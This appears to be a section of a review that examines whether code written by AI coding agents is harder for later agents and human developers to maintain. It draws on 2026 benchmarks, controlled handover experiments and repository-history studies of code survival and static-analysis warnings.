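*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that gives agents more freedom. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each made up of three real changes from the project's history. A short instruction describes the behaviour each change should produce, and the agent decides how to implement it.

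Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They attempted the second and third changes once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once starting from their own earlier work, which gave 1,996 pairs. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so the agents had no memory of their earlier work. Pan and colleagues confirmed that the developers' own patches pass all of an episode's tests in sequence, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately makes obsolete, so if an earlier test fails in an agent's version, the fault must come from the agent's code.

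Both runs start from identical code on the first change in each episode, so that change serves as a check for chance differences. On it, the runs that went on to build on the agent's own work did 1.8 points better. On the later changes, they did 5.6 points worse (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. The loss was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third.

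These figures count only the tests for the new task. If all the tests from earlier tasks must pass too, success falls from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own, a loss of 14.0 points. The loss depends heavily on the state of the agents' starting code:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code | Difference | Difference on new task alone |
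|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

An inherited failure is a test of an earlier task that already fails in the starting code. About two thirds of the agents' starting codebases had at least one. Part of the 21.9-point loss is automatic, because an agent that doesn't repair the old failure can't succeed by this standard. But agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task itself. Weighted by the number of pairs, the cases with inherited failures account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks.

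One project, python-unidiff, reads files that list changes to code. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The developer had made the string behave like an open file. The agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent used the developer's method and passed when it started from the developer's code, but it copied its line-splitting method and failed again when it started from its own.

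Not all inherited failures are bugs of this kind. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, the tests failed because names or attributes were missing or function signatures did not match. Some of these agents may have written working code under names that the developers' tests did not expect. In the 38% where the earlier code ran but gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was 4.4 points (interval 1.0 to 7.7).

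When the starting code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the new task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers'. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so any disadvantage on this measure is probably no larger than half a point. But the measure also requires that the earlier tests still pass. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. A small disadvantage is still possible, so Pan and colleagues overstate the result by calling such code as good a starting point as the developers' own.

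In one of the paper's examples, code that passed its tests caused trouble later. The first task was to make parse_crontab, which interprets schedules for automatic jobs, work with Python 3. The developer defined two missing names once for the whole file, while Claude Code replaced the old names only in the function that the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, other code in the file relied on the shared names, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because it didn't define them. The same kind of structural fault makes the invoicing program with nine copies of its rounding rule hard to change.

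In most of the 619 pairs with clean starting code, agents had the same result from both starting points. They succeeded only from the developers' code in 36 pairs and only from their own in 53. None of six properties of the agent's earlier change, such as its size or complexity, predicted the 36 failures from the agents' own code. But with so few cases, the analysis could miss a large effect. The interval for complexity includes a fivefold increase in the odds of failure.

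An agent was more likely to succeed from its own code and fail from the developers' code if its earlier change was less complex than the developers' change, or if it had already touched functions that the next task needed. The evidence on complexity is weaker, because complexity did not predict failures or token use. Agents that had already touched those functions also used fewer tokens, but an agent could not aim for this in advance, because the measure is based on the developers' next patch.

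### Why inherited failures persist

In the experiments with inherited failures, nobody had asked the successor to repair the old fault. But agents often leave such faults in place even when the request covers them. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 flawed solutions that an earlier agent had submitted as complete. Five newer agents received the original request and the flawed solution, with no warning that anything was wrong.

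On tasks in code repositories, these agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from a flawed solution than when they started the same task from scratch, even though the median flawed solution already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agents kept most of the existing work and used it to decide what was left to do, instead of checking it against the request.

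Such failures can do more harm in longer chains. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects. Ten agents completed about 95% of requests attempted one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with every test passing. Requests failed about twice as often on a broken repository as on a clean one. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When they judged whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time.

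A simple outside check raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. Mistakes that the agent repaired no longer hurt later requests. However, the repairs also broke some working tests, increasing the share of chains with this problem by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Comparisons without a paired run can greatly exaggerate the damage. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark of successive requests, reports that success at a stage was 47.6 points higher when the agent had passed the previous stage. But an agent that fails one stage may be working on a harder project. In SWE-Maintain, agents that started from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks where their own earlier work had passed and on only 23.7% of those where it had failed. Their earlier work was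 not in the starting code, so the 30.6-point difference comes entirely from the tasks.

SWE-Maintain probably also overstates the problem for well-tested projects, because it hides the tests for earlier tasks from the agents. Developers normally add tests with each change, so the next agent can run them and see what is broken. Pan and colleagues recommend running all of them after every change. This would catch failures soon after the change that caused them, but it can't catch failures in behaviour that nobody thought to test.

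### Does passing agent code still carry a cost?

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to conflict on agent code that passes its tests. CodeThread found a loss of about five points, while SWE-Maintain found a small gain that could be zero. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because treating the pairs as independent gives an interval for CodeThread's loss of roughly 3.5 to 6.7 points, which does not overlap with SWE-Maintain's interval.

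The size of the tasks may explain much of the difference. About two thirds of CodeThread's net loss comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where the second step changes an average of five files and almost 11 functions. The median change in SWE-Maintain affects one file and 17 lines. CodeThread's tasks from SWE-bench Verified are closer to that size, and their pooled loss was only 3.1 points, which is consistent with SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone. Agent code may therefore be a worse starting point mainly for large changes. However, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. A faulty test that depends on a detail of the human code is more likely to fail when the agent starts from its own version.

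The later tasks also differ in how much they involve the agent's earlier work, and earlier code can't have much effect on a task that doesn't require the agent to touch it. In CodeThread, the second step returns to functions that the agent has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones, and only 122 change a file that an earlier developer patch also changed.

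Both studies select their cases by earlier success. SWE-Maintain's clean starting code comes from episodes in which the agent had done well so far, and the success rates from the developers' code show that these episodes were easier. Poor structure is less likely to cause a failure on an easy task. CodeThread removes agent functions that already solve the second step, which are the cases where agent code would be most useful. SWE-Maintain had only ten such cases, and removing them barely changed its result.

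The studies also use different tests. SWE-Maintain's tests target what the agent was asked to change. CodeThread uses the project's existing tests, which had missed the bug reported in many of the second steps, so more faults in the rewritten functions could go undetected. Finally, CodeThread's models are older. The weakness may be fading, or it may never have affected some models much, as GPT-5's loss of 1.0 points suggests.

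In one BOBA experiment with newer models, agents retried each earlier request until their code passed, and the researchers then compared how often the agents completed the next request starting from this code and from human code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on human code and 95.9% on its own, Claude Fable 5 95.1% and 92.8%, and Claude Opus 5 94.8% and 91.2%. The gap was under four points for every model, but these agents rarely fail, so the relative difference in failure rates can be large. Claude Opus 5 failed 5.2% of requests on human code and 8.8% on its own, or about 1.7 times as often.

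Starting from agent code that passes its tests thus seems to lower success on the later task by between zero and about five points, depending on the model and the task. Broken code lowers it more. In BOBA, requests on a broken repository failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same requests on the developers' code. In CodeThread too, harmful starting code differed most clearly in its behaviour, and complexity had no predictive value. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment is consistent with this, since their agent passed as many tests on messy code as on clean code with the same behaviour.

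These results don't rule out a larger effect of structure over a longer period. CodeThread has two steps and SWE-Maintain three, and half of SWE-Maintain's projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python. An agent can read all of a program that small before changing it. BOBA's chains are longer, but 20 requests are still few compared with years of development.

Untested behaviour can also take a long time to cause trouble. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source projects that later needed a repair, typically after about three months. One of these changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copies of libraries. The new method looked for a marker file that conda, a popular tool for creating such environments, didn't create, so pytest began collecting tests from installed libraries.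 The change had passed its tests and a review, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

Eleven models attempted the original changes. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect that developers later had to repair. When the researchers described the defect in advance, the average rose to 91.2%. The agents could usually write the right code but did not foresee the need for it. The experiment can't show whether people are better at this, because every human version in the set had the defect. It does show that code can pass its tests, which is how CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and BOBA all define sound starting code, and still have faults that matter months later.

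### Build-and-Find: recovering the design from the code

Before changing a program, a successor has to work out what its author intended. *Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026) measures this step separately. A builder agent writes a program from a detailed specification. A finder agent receives only the resulting files and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about the intended behaviour and design. One question is about how a web framework arranges its middleware, the layers of code that process each web request. The finder can answer it by locating the code that registers and calls these layers.

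The study covers two programs, a small database and a small web framework. Six models, each at high and low effort, served as both builders and finders. They produced 48 repositories, of which 41 compiled.

Finders answered 96.7% of the questions correctly when they had the code and 97.2% when they saw only the questions. The right design choices were so conventional that a capable model could pick them out without reading the code, so these scores don't measure anything about the code. In a small additional check without answer options, finders were right in 38 of 48 responses with the code and 13 of 48 without it, which suggests that open questions would make a better test.

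Lin relies instead on the number of bytes the finders read in a repository. For each finder and task, Lin divides the bytes read in a builder's repositories by the lowest figure for any builder, counting only runs with no wrong answers. The builder's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. If one finder reads 1.2 times the minimum and another reads 1.5 times, the score is √(1.2 × 1.5), or about 1.34. Among the high-effort builders, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 1.03, followed by GPT-5.4-mini with 1.32.

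A low score may mean that the design is easy to find or that there is less code to read. The finders could guess most answers, so the amount they read also partly reflects how carefully they chose to check. They agreed only moderately about which repositories took the least reading. Nobody compared the agents' repositories with human ones. Nobody asked a successor to change them either, so the study doesn't show whether code that takes less reading is also easier to modify.

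The builders differed most clearly in how much of the specification they had implemented, from 70% to 100%. Even the best explanation of a design can't help a successor who needs a part the builder left out, as happened with the three missing files in MONAI.

Finders also did slightly better than expected with repositories from their own model family. If this holds more widely, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain may understate how much agent code hinders later work, because in both studies the same model wrote the code and did the later task. A different agent, or a human programmer, might have had more trouble.

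## People taking over code written with AI

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that human developers made 86% to 89% of the later modifications to agent-written code in the projects it examined.

A person can struggle with a program because the code is poor or because they don't understand it, and AI can affect both. In the formula for latent quality, AI changes x, the code. It can also change a, the successor, because the successor is often the developer who produced the code. A developer who wrote the code by hand had to understand it, while one who accepted it from an AI system may never have understood it. Researchers have studied these two effects in separate experiments.

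### A handover between strangers

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied the first effect by giving developers code they had never seen. They published their design and hypotheses in advance. Of the 151 people who completed the experiment, 95% were professional developers. Participants worked from home on RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,000 lines in 47 files. Senior consultants had built it for the experiment, with deliberately substandard code.

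In phase 1, participants added a filter for the total time a recipe takes and fixed a planted bug. Those who preferred working with AI used whichever assistants they liked, and the rest worked without AI. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In phase 2, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for the cost per serving, without using AI. Forty built on code written with AI and 35 on code written without it. The instructions in both phases were to write code that was easy to read and maintain.

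Borg and colleagues compared how long phase 2 took, the finished project's CodeHealth, and its test coverage, which is the share of lines its tests run. They also asked the developers how productive they had felt.

| Phase 2 result | Started from AI-assisted code | Started from other code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
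| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In phase 1, by contrast, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The paper estimates that habitual AI users saved 56% of their time in one place and about 60% in another. These gains are less certain because participants worked the way they preferred instead of being randomly assigned. The AI group had more Java beginners, which if anything should have slowed it down.

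The starting code did influence what the successors wrote. Of those who built on AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others. They also introduced long compound conditions more often (18% versus 3%), typically by adding a check on cost to an existing condition that checked the search text and the time. Those who built on the other code more often passed loose numbers and text between functions (26% versus 8%). The researchers compared many such faults, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The differences had little net effect on CodeHealth.

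### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in phase 2 but had 75. With that many, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. A slowdown of that size would make the average person working on AI-assisted code slower than about three quarters of the people working on other code. The chance falls to 57% for a difference of half a standard deviation and to 17% for a fifth. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

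The interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code, against a median of 173 minutes on the other code. AI assistance in phase 1 could therefore have halved the successor's time or lengthened it by about a fifth. If the slowdown were 38 minutes and every later change took about as long as the first, two later changes would cancel out the 31% of time that AI saved in phase 1.

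A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an assumption about which effects were plausible beforehand, was also inconclusive. Successors needed an estimated 12.6% less time with code by habitual AI users, but the interval ran from 45% less to 33% more. The probability that AI-assisted code made them faster was 76% under a neutral assumption and less than 40% under a pessimistic one.

Much of the measured time also had little to do with the inherited code. Many participants were new to the Java tools involved or had trouble setting up the project on their own computers. One reported that the code changes probably took less than five minutes, although the whole task took an hour and a half. About half of the participants did not finish in one sitting, and the researchers had to rely on time estimates from most of that group.

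Only about a third of the people invited to phase 2 submitted a valid solution. The completion times would not show whether bad code had made people give up. There is no obvious sign that it did, since each solution went to about three people and the share who finished was similar in both groups.

The task was also an easy test of the code's structure. The cost filter closely resembled the time filter the first developer had just added, so a successor could often follow its pattern. One participant said adding it took fewer than ten lines. Every solution had passed its acceptance tests before the handover. An experiment with 75 people would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one Patel and colleagues found with agents as successors.

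The Bayesian analysis does show one small advantage for AI. CodeHealth after phase 2 was about 0.10 points higher (0.02 to 0.19) if a habitual AI user had written the phase 1 solution with AI. The first developer's skill seems to have mattered more, since CodeHealth was 0.16 points higher when that developer was advanced in Java rather than a beginner.

However, the researchers averaged CodeHealth over the whole project, giving large files more weight. A developer can raise this average by adding a lot of tidy code without improving the function that the successor has to change. One AI user added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library, and got the second-highest score in phase 1. The developer who apparently inherited this solution took 5.5 hours, more than twice the group's median. This is a single case, and the paper describes this developer as ambitious,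 so the extra time may have gone into improvements.

Borg's employer sells CodeHealth, and three other authors work for a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. Publishing the design in advance and releasing the data make it harder for these commercial interests to shape the results. A bigger limitation is the age of the data, which comes from an experiment run from October 2024 to January 2025. The most common assistants were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw no participant hand the whole task to an autonomous agent.

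There seems to be no published experiment yet in which new developers take over code that a coding agent wrote. In the closest one, people extended code that an agent had written for them.

### Extending a program that an agent wrote

Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for the understanding that people lose by leaving work to AI. The term can refer to one person's understanding of their work or to a team's shared understanding of a system. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have measured it on actual programs.

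*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited the files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students did not know that questions and a second task would follow.

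As expected, the students who used the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise names used in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick their own snippet from two equivalent ones | 59% | 96% |
| Identify the purpose of a piece of code | 63% | 86% |
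| Predict the effect of changing it | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent's users barely recognised their own code. That question mostly tests memory, though, and a developer can open the file and look. Not knowing a piece of code's purpose is more serious. The question about the effect of a change is the closest to later maintenance, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves. The first explanation is not very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

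The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way to win, coloured symbols for the players and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this part, so the students who had used the agent earlier had to work on the code themselves. They met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements than the other group, but the 95% interval runs from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

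This near-tie may hide two opposite effects. According to a statistical model of the results, the agent's users gained about 18 points because they started from a more complete game and lost about 20 because they understood their code less well. This split is less reliable than the overall comparison because the researchers randomized which tool students used, but not how well they understood their code. Students who understood their code may have done better for other reasons. The model adjusts for scores on a web programming quiz, but the quiz can't capture every difference in ability.

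The better starting code is a benefit of using an agent. A developer who needs one more feature soon may do just as well with a sound program they half understand as with a weaker one they know thoroughly. But the students' games were small enough to relearn in a few minutes, and a larger program would take much longer.

How the students reviewed the agent's work may also have mattered. Those who accepted changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the quiz beforehand. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Agent users also understood their code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments. This casts some doubt on the common practice of counting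 comments as a sign of maintainable code, although this too is only a correlation, among 27 students.

### Learning a library with and without AI

A successor also needs to know the tools a program relies on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers still learn these tools when AI helps with the work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. The 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, all knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once.

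Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using the Trio library. A random half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. The researchers checked screen recordings because, in an early pilot, about a third of the group without AI had used it anyway.

Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is 15%. Either way, the gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance would produce one that large in about one of every hundred experiments. Participants with AI were not significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 participants without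 it did not.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. Someone who takes over code and is weak at debugging would have trouble with the kind of failure that agents tend to leave in it.

The quiz covered the library in general, and nobody had to modify the code they had just written. It came straight after the tasks, and Balepur and colleagues likewise tested their students in a single session of about two hours. Maintenance often begins months later, when people have forgotten much of even the code they wrote by hand. The gap in understanding could shrink over that time, or it could grow if developers keep leaving the work to AI and get less practice.

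The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
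| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been keener learners. The first and last groups produced their code in much the same way and differed mainly in whether they asked about it afterwards. If those questions caused the higher scores, spending a few extra minutes on them at delivery could preserve much of the understanding needed for later work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) says that no study has yet traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

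## What repository histories show about AI-written code

The handover experiments lasted a few hours and covered one or two later changes, while version histories cover years of work. Git, the system most projects use, stores every commit with its author, date and message, so researchers can look for code written with AI and follow what happens to it. The people who later modify the code are the projects' real maintainers, making changes that actually came up. But nobody randomly assigned the code to AI or human authors, or wrote a human version of the same code for comparison.

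### From commits to measures of quality

Researchers look for several outcomes in these records:

- Survival: how long a line stays in the project before somebody changes or deletes it.
- Churn: how much code developers rewrite soon after adding it.
- Reverts: whether a later commit undoes the change.
- Fixes: whether later commits repair bugs in the code.
- Persistent warnings: whether an analyser's complaints about the new code still apply to the latest version.

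Each of these needs a counting rule. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), for example, counts the commits that touch a pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge. A commit that adds a planned feature counts as much as one that repairs a bug. The same study identifies reverts by the wording of the commit message.

Even line survival depends on the rule used to track lines. If a developer moves a function to another file unchanged, a program that tracks line numbers will record its lines as deleted, while one that matches text will find them in the new file.

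### How researchers recognise AI-written code

Some AI tools label the commits they help write. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for commits made by known AI accounts and for commit messages that name an AI tool as co-author. They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed 99. The repository of the remaining one was no longer available. These labels don't show how much of a commit the tool wrote, and the search misses code pasted from a chatbot and commits made with the label switched off.

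In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used code comments to identify AI-generated code. They searched for 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT", used rules and an AI model to discard irrelevant matches, and worked out which function or file each comment described. In a sample of 100 functions selected this way, the comments did describe 87 as AI-generated.

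Commit messages are less reliable. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, looked for messages about fixing problems that AI had caused, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Their search required a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase of blame and the name of an AI tool, all close together. Even so, of the 715 commits that were accessible and not duplicates, only 230 (32%) fixed AI-written code. "Fix issues reported by Copilot" has all the required words, but it means that Copilot found the issues rather than causing them. "Fix bugs by Cursor" could mean either.

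These methods also find different kinds of AI use. *Agentic Much?* (2026) identified AI-assisted commits by the traces that coding agents leave, and found that they were larger than human commits. Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI-written code were smaller, changing fewer files and lines. Both results may be right, because most of the comments in Mao and colleagues' sample credit general chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often use these chatbots for a single function, whereas an agent can edit a whole project.

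AI-written code that a search misses usually ends up in the human comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike. If 30% of the supposedly human code came from AI, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7. Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their human code from before the first visible use of AI in each repository. Liu and colleagues did not use a human baseline because they considered it too unreliable.

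### How long warnings last

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit. They counted a warning as an issue the AI had introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each issue was still in the repository's latest version.

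About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the code.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
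| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Even among the newest issues, nearly four fifths were already gone, yet far more of the old ones remained than would have if maintainers removed them at a steady pace. This suggests that most issues disappear quickly and the rest tend to stay, but the inference is rough because the age groups come from different projects and assistants.

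Individual cases vary just as widely in how long a flaw lasts. In the web-scraping project firecrawl, the coding agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to another project. The request can leave the program waiting forever, and it is still in the code.

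The 22.7% figure could understate neglect, because an issue also counts as resolved if somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file. The researchers' check of their method also suggests that the figure depends on a few large commits. Their accuracy figures imply that the program classed 45 of the 99 issues they examined by hand as surviving, and people classed 48 that way, which is about twice the overall rate. The overall rate weights every issue equally, so a few commits with thousands of short-lived issues could pull it well below the rate for a typical commit.

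It is also unclear whether 22.7% is bad, since the study has no figure for human code. Overall, the AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). This comparison somewhat favors the AI, because a smell counts as fixed if it disappears for any reason, including the deletion of the code around it. In the more serious categories, however, the AI commits introduced more errors than they fixed and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

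Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, looked only at pull requests in which agents fixed bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube before and after each of 1,210 merges and found new issues in 190 (about 16%). The share was 13% for OpenAI's Codex and 53% for Claude Code, but Claude Code made only 15 of the pull requests. Once Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of lines changed, the agents no longer differed significantly. A single pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. This study has no human baseline either, and it didn't follow the issues after the merge.

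Mao and colleagues compared each piece of AI-written code with human code of similar length from the same repository, in the same language and preferably the same directory. CodeQL, an analyser that looks mainly for security problems, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal. Most structural metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, differed little or not at all. Orlanski and colleagues found a much larger gap between agents' programs and human repositories. One likely reason is that Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had chosen to keep, often after revising it.

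### Follow-up changes and fixes

Mao and colleagues found little difference between AI-written and human code in the first week after a commit. Over 30 and 90 days, however, developers changed the AI-written code more often, more people worked on it, and it took longer to stabilise. The averages were low, so a minority of commits with repeated changes probably accounts for most of the difference.

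The way the researchers chose the human code may explain part of this result. They took it from periods when a project had reached a mature size and was no longer growing or shrinking quickly. Code written at such a time will probably have fewer changes over the next 90 days, whoever wrote it. The AI-written code came later and could date from a busy period.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Agent-created files received fewer and smaller later changes than human-created files, and a lower share of those changes were bug fixes. The most common reason for changing an agent-created file was to add a feature (about 22% of commits), while fixes made up about 12%. The study took these reasons from labels in the commit messages, such as "feat" and "fix", which developers often confuse.

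*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) started from bug fixes instead. For each human commit that fixed a bug, the researchers checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file. They compared how often this happened with AI's share of the project's commits. If AI commits caused bugs as often as others, the ratio should be close to 1. It was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

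But the previous commit to a file often has nothing to do with the bug. People tend to make several commits in a row to the same file, so a human fix will often follow a human commit for reasons unrelated to quality. The count also leaves out fixes that AI made. A developer who writes a feature with Claude Code may well use Claude Code to repair it, and then the bug isn't counted.

Tufano and colleagues studied what goes wrong rather than how often. Besides the 230 commits, they examined 299 conversations in which ChatGPT had apparently made a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. They sorted the issues they found into 87 types, 50 of which did not appear in five earlier taxonomies. Functional errors made up 38.8% of the examples. In one, Copilot updated a library to a new version but invented the checksum used to confirm that the download is genuine, so the program would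 have rejected the correct file.

Maintainability and readability made up only 11.8% of the examples but came up in 95% of the interviews, partly because the interviewers asked about the main categories directly. Commit messages are also a poor place to look for bad structure. A developer who fixes a crash has a specific failure to report and a tool to blame, while one who spends an extra hour working through tangled code may leave no record of it. Unsuitable algorithms accounted for 7 examples in commits and 54 in the conversations, probably because developers rejected them before committing. The search also missed every developer who fixed an AI's mistake without mentioning it.

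### Does AI-written code survive longer?

Studies of survival usually report a hazard ratio. This compares how likely two groups of lines are to be modified at any given moment, counting only lines that nobody has modified yet. A ratio above 1 means that developers modify AI-written lines sooner. If the ratio, HR, stays constant over time, then

share of AI lines surviving = (share of human lines surviving)^HR

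If 80% of human-written lines were still unchanged after six months, a hazard ratio of 1.11 would mean that about 78% (0.8^1.11) of AI-written lines were unchanged.

The 1.11 comes from Xia and Miller's study of 182 repositories, one of several studies that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compares. That figure was not distinguishable from 1, but AI-written lines were about 1.5 times as likely as human-written lines to undergo a corrective change. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines survived longer than those of every agent they examined, though the differences were small. Kraishan found that developers changed some agents' code less often than human code.

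*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* analysed one dataset in 88 ways to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. The dataset contains 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories. The analyses differed in how they followed a line, whether they counted lines or whole pull requests, and whether they compared code only within the same repository, among other choices.

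For Devin, which works with little supervision, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories showed that developers modified its code sooner. Those comparisons treated every line as separate evidence, even though a maintainer who deletes a 5,000-line file makes only one decision. When the researchers accounted for such links between lines in the same repository, only three of the 22 results remained significant, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within repositories found no difference.

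Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to survive longer than human code under all but one of the methods. The exception was counting blocks of lines and following them by line number.

The reasons found for later changes also depended on how commits were classified. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements of why a commit changed the code (a kappa of 0.38), while three AI models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). Developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when commits were classified by the keyword rules. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes also depended on the classifier.

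Even a perfectly measured survival rate would be hard to interpret. A line may survive because it is good, because nobody uses the feature, or because the maintainers are afraid to touch it. Mao and colleagues found that a second developer took an average of 28 days to change AI-written code and 11 days to change human-written code. The longer delay could mean the AI-written code needed less attention from others or that others avoided it.

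Rewriting is just as ambiguous. A developer may replace code because it was bad, because the requirements changed, or because an agent can produce a new version in a minute. Suppose the successor in the invoicing example updates only five of the nine copies of the rounding rule for the second currency. The other four are now bugs, but a survival study would count them in the program's favour because they remain unchanged.

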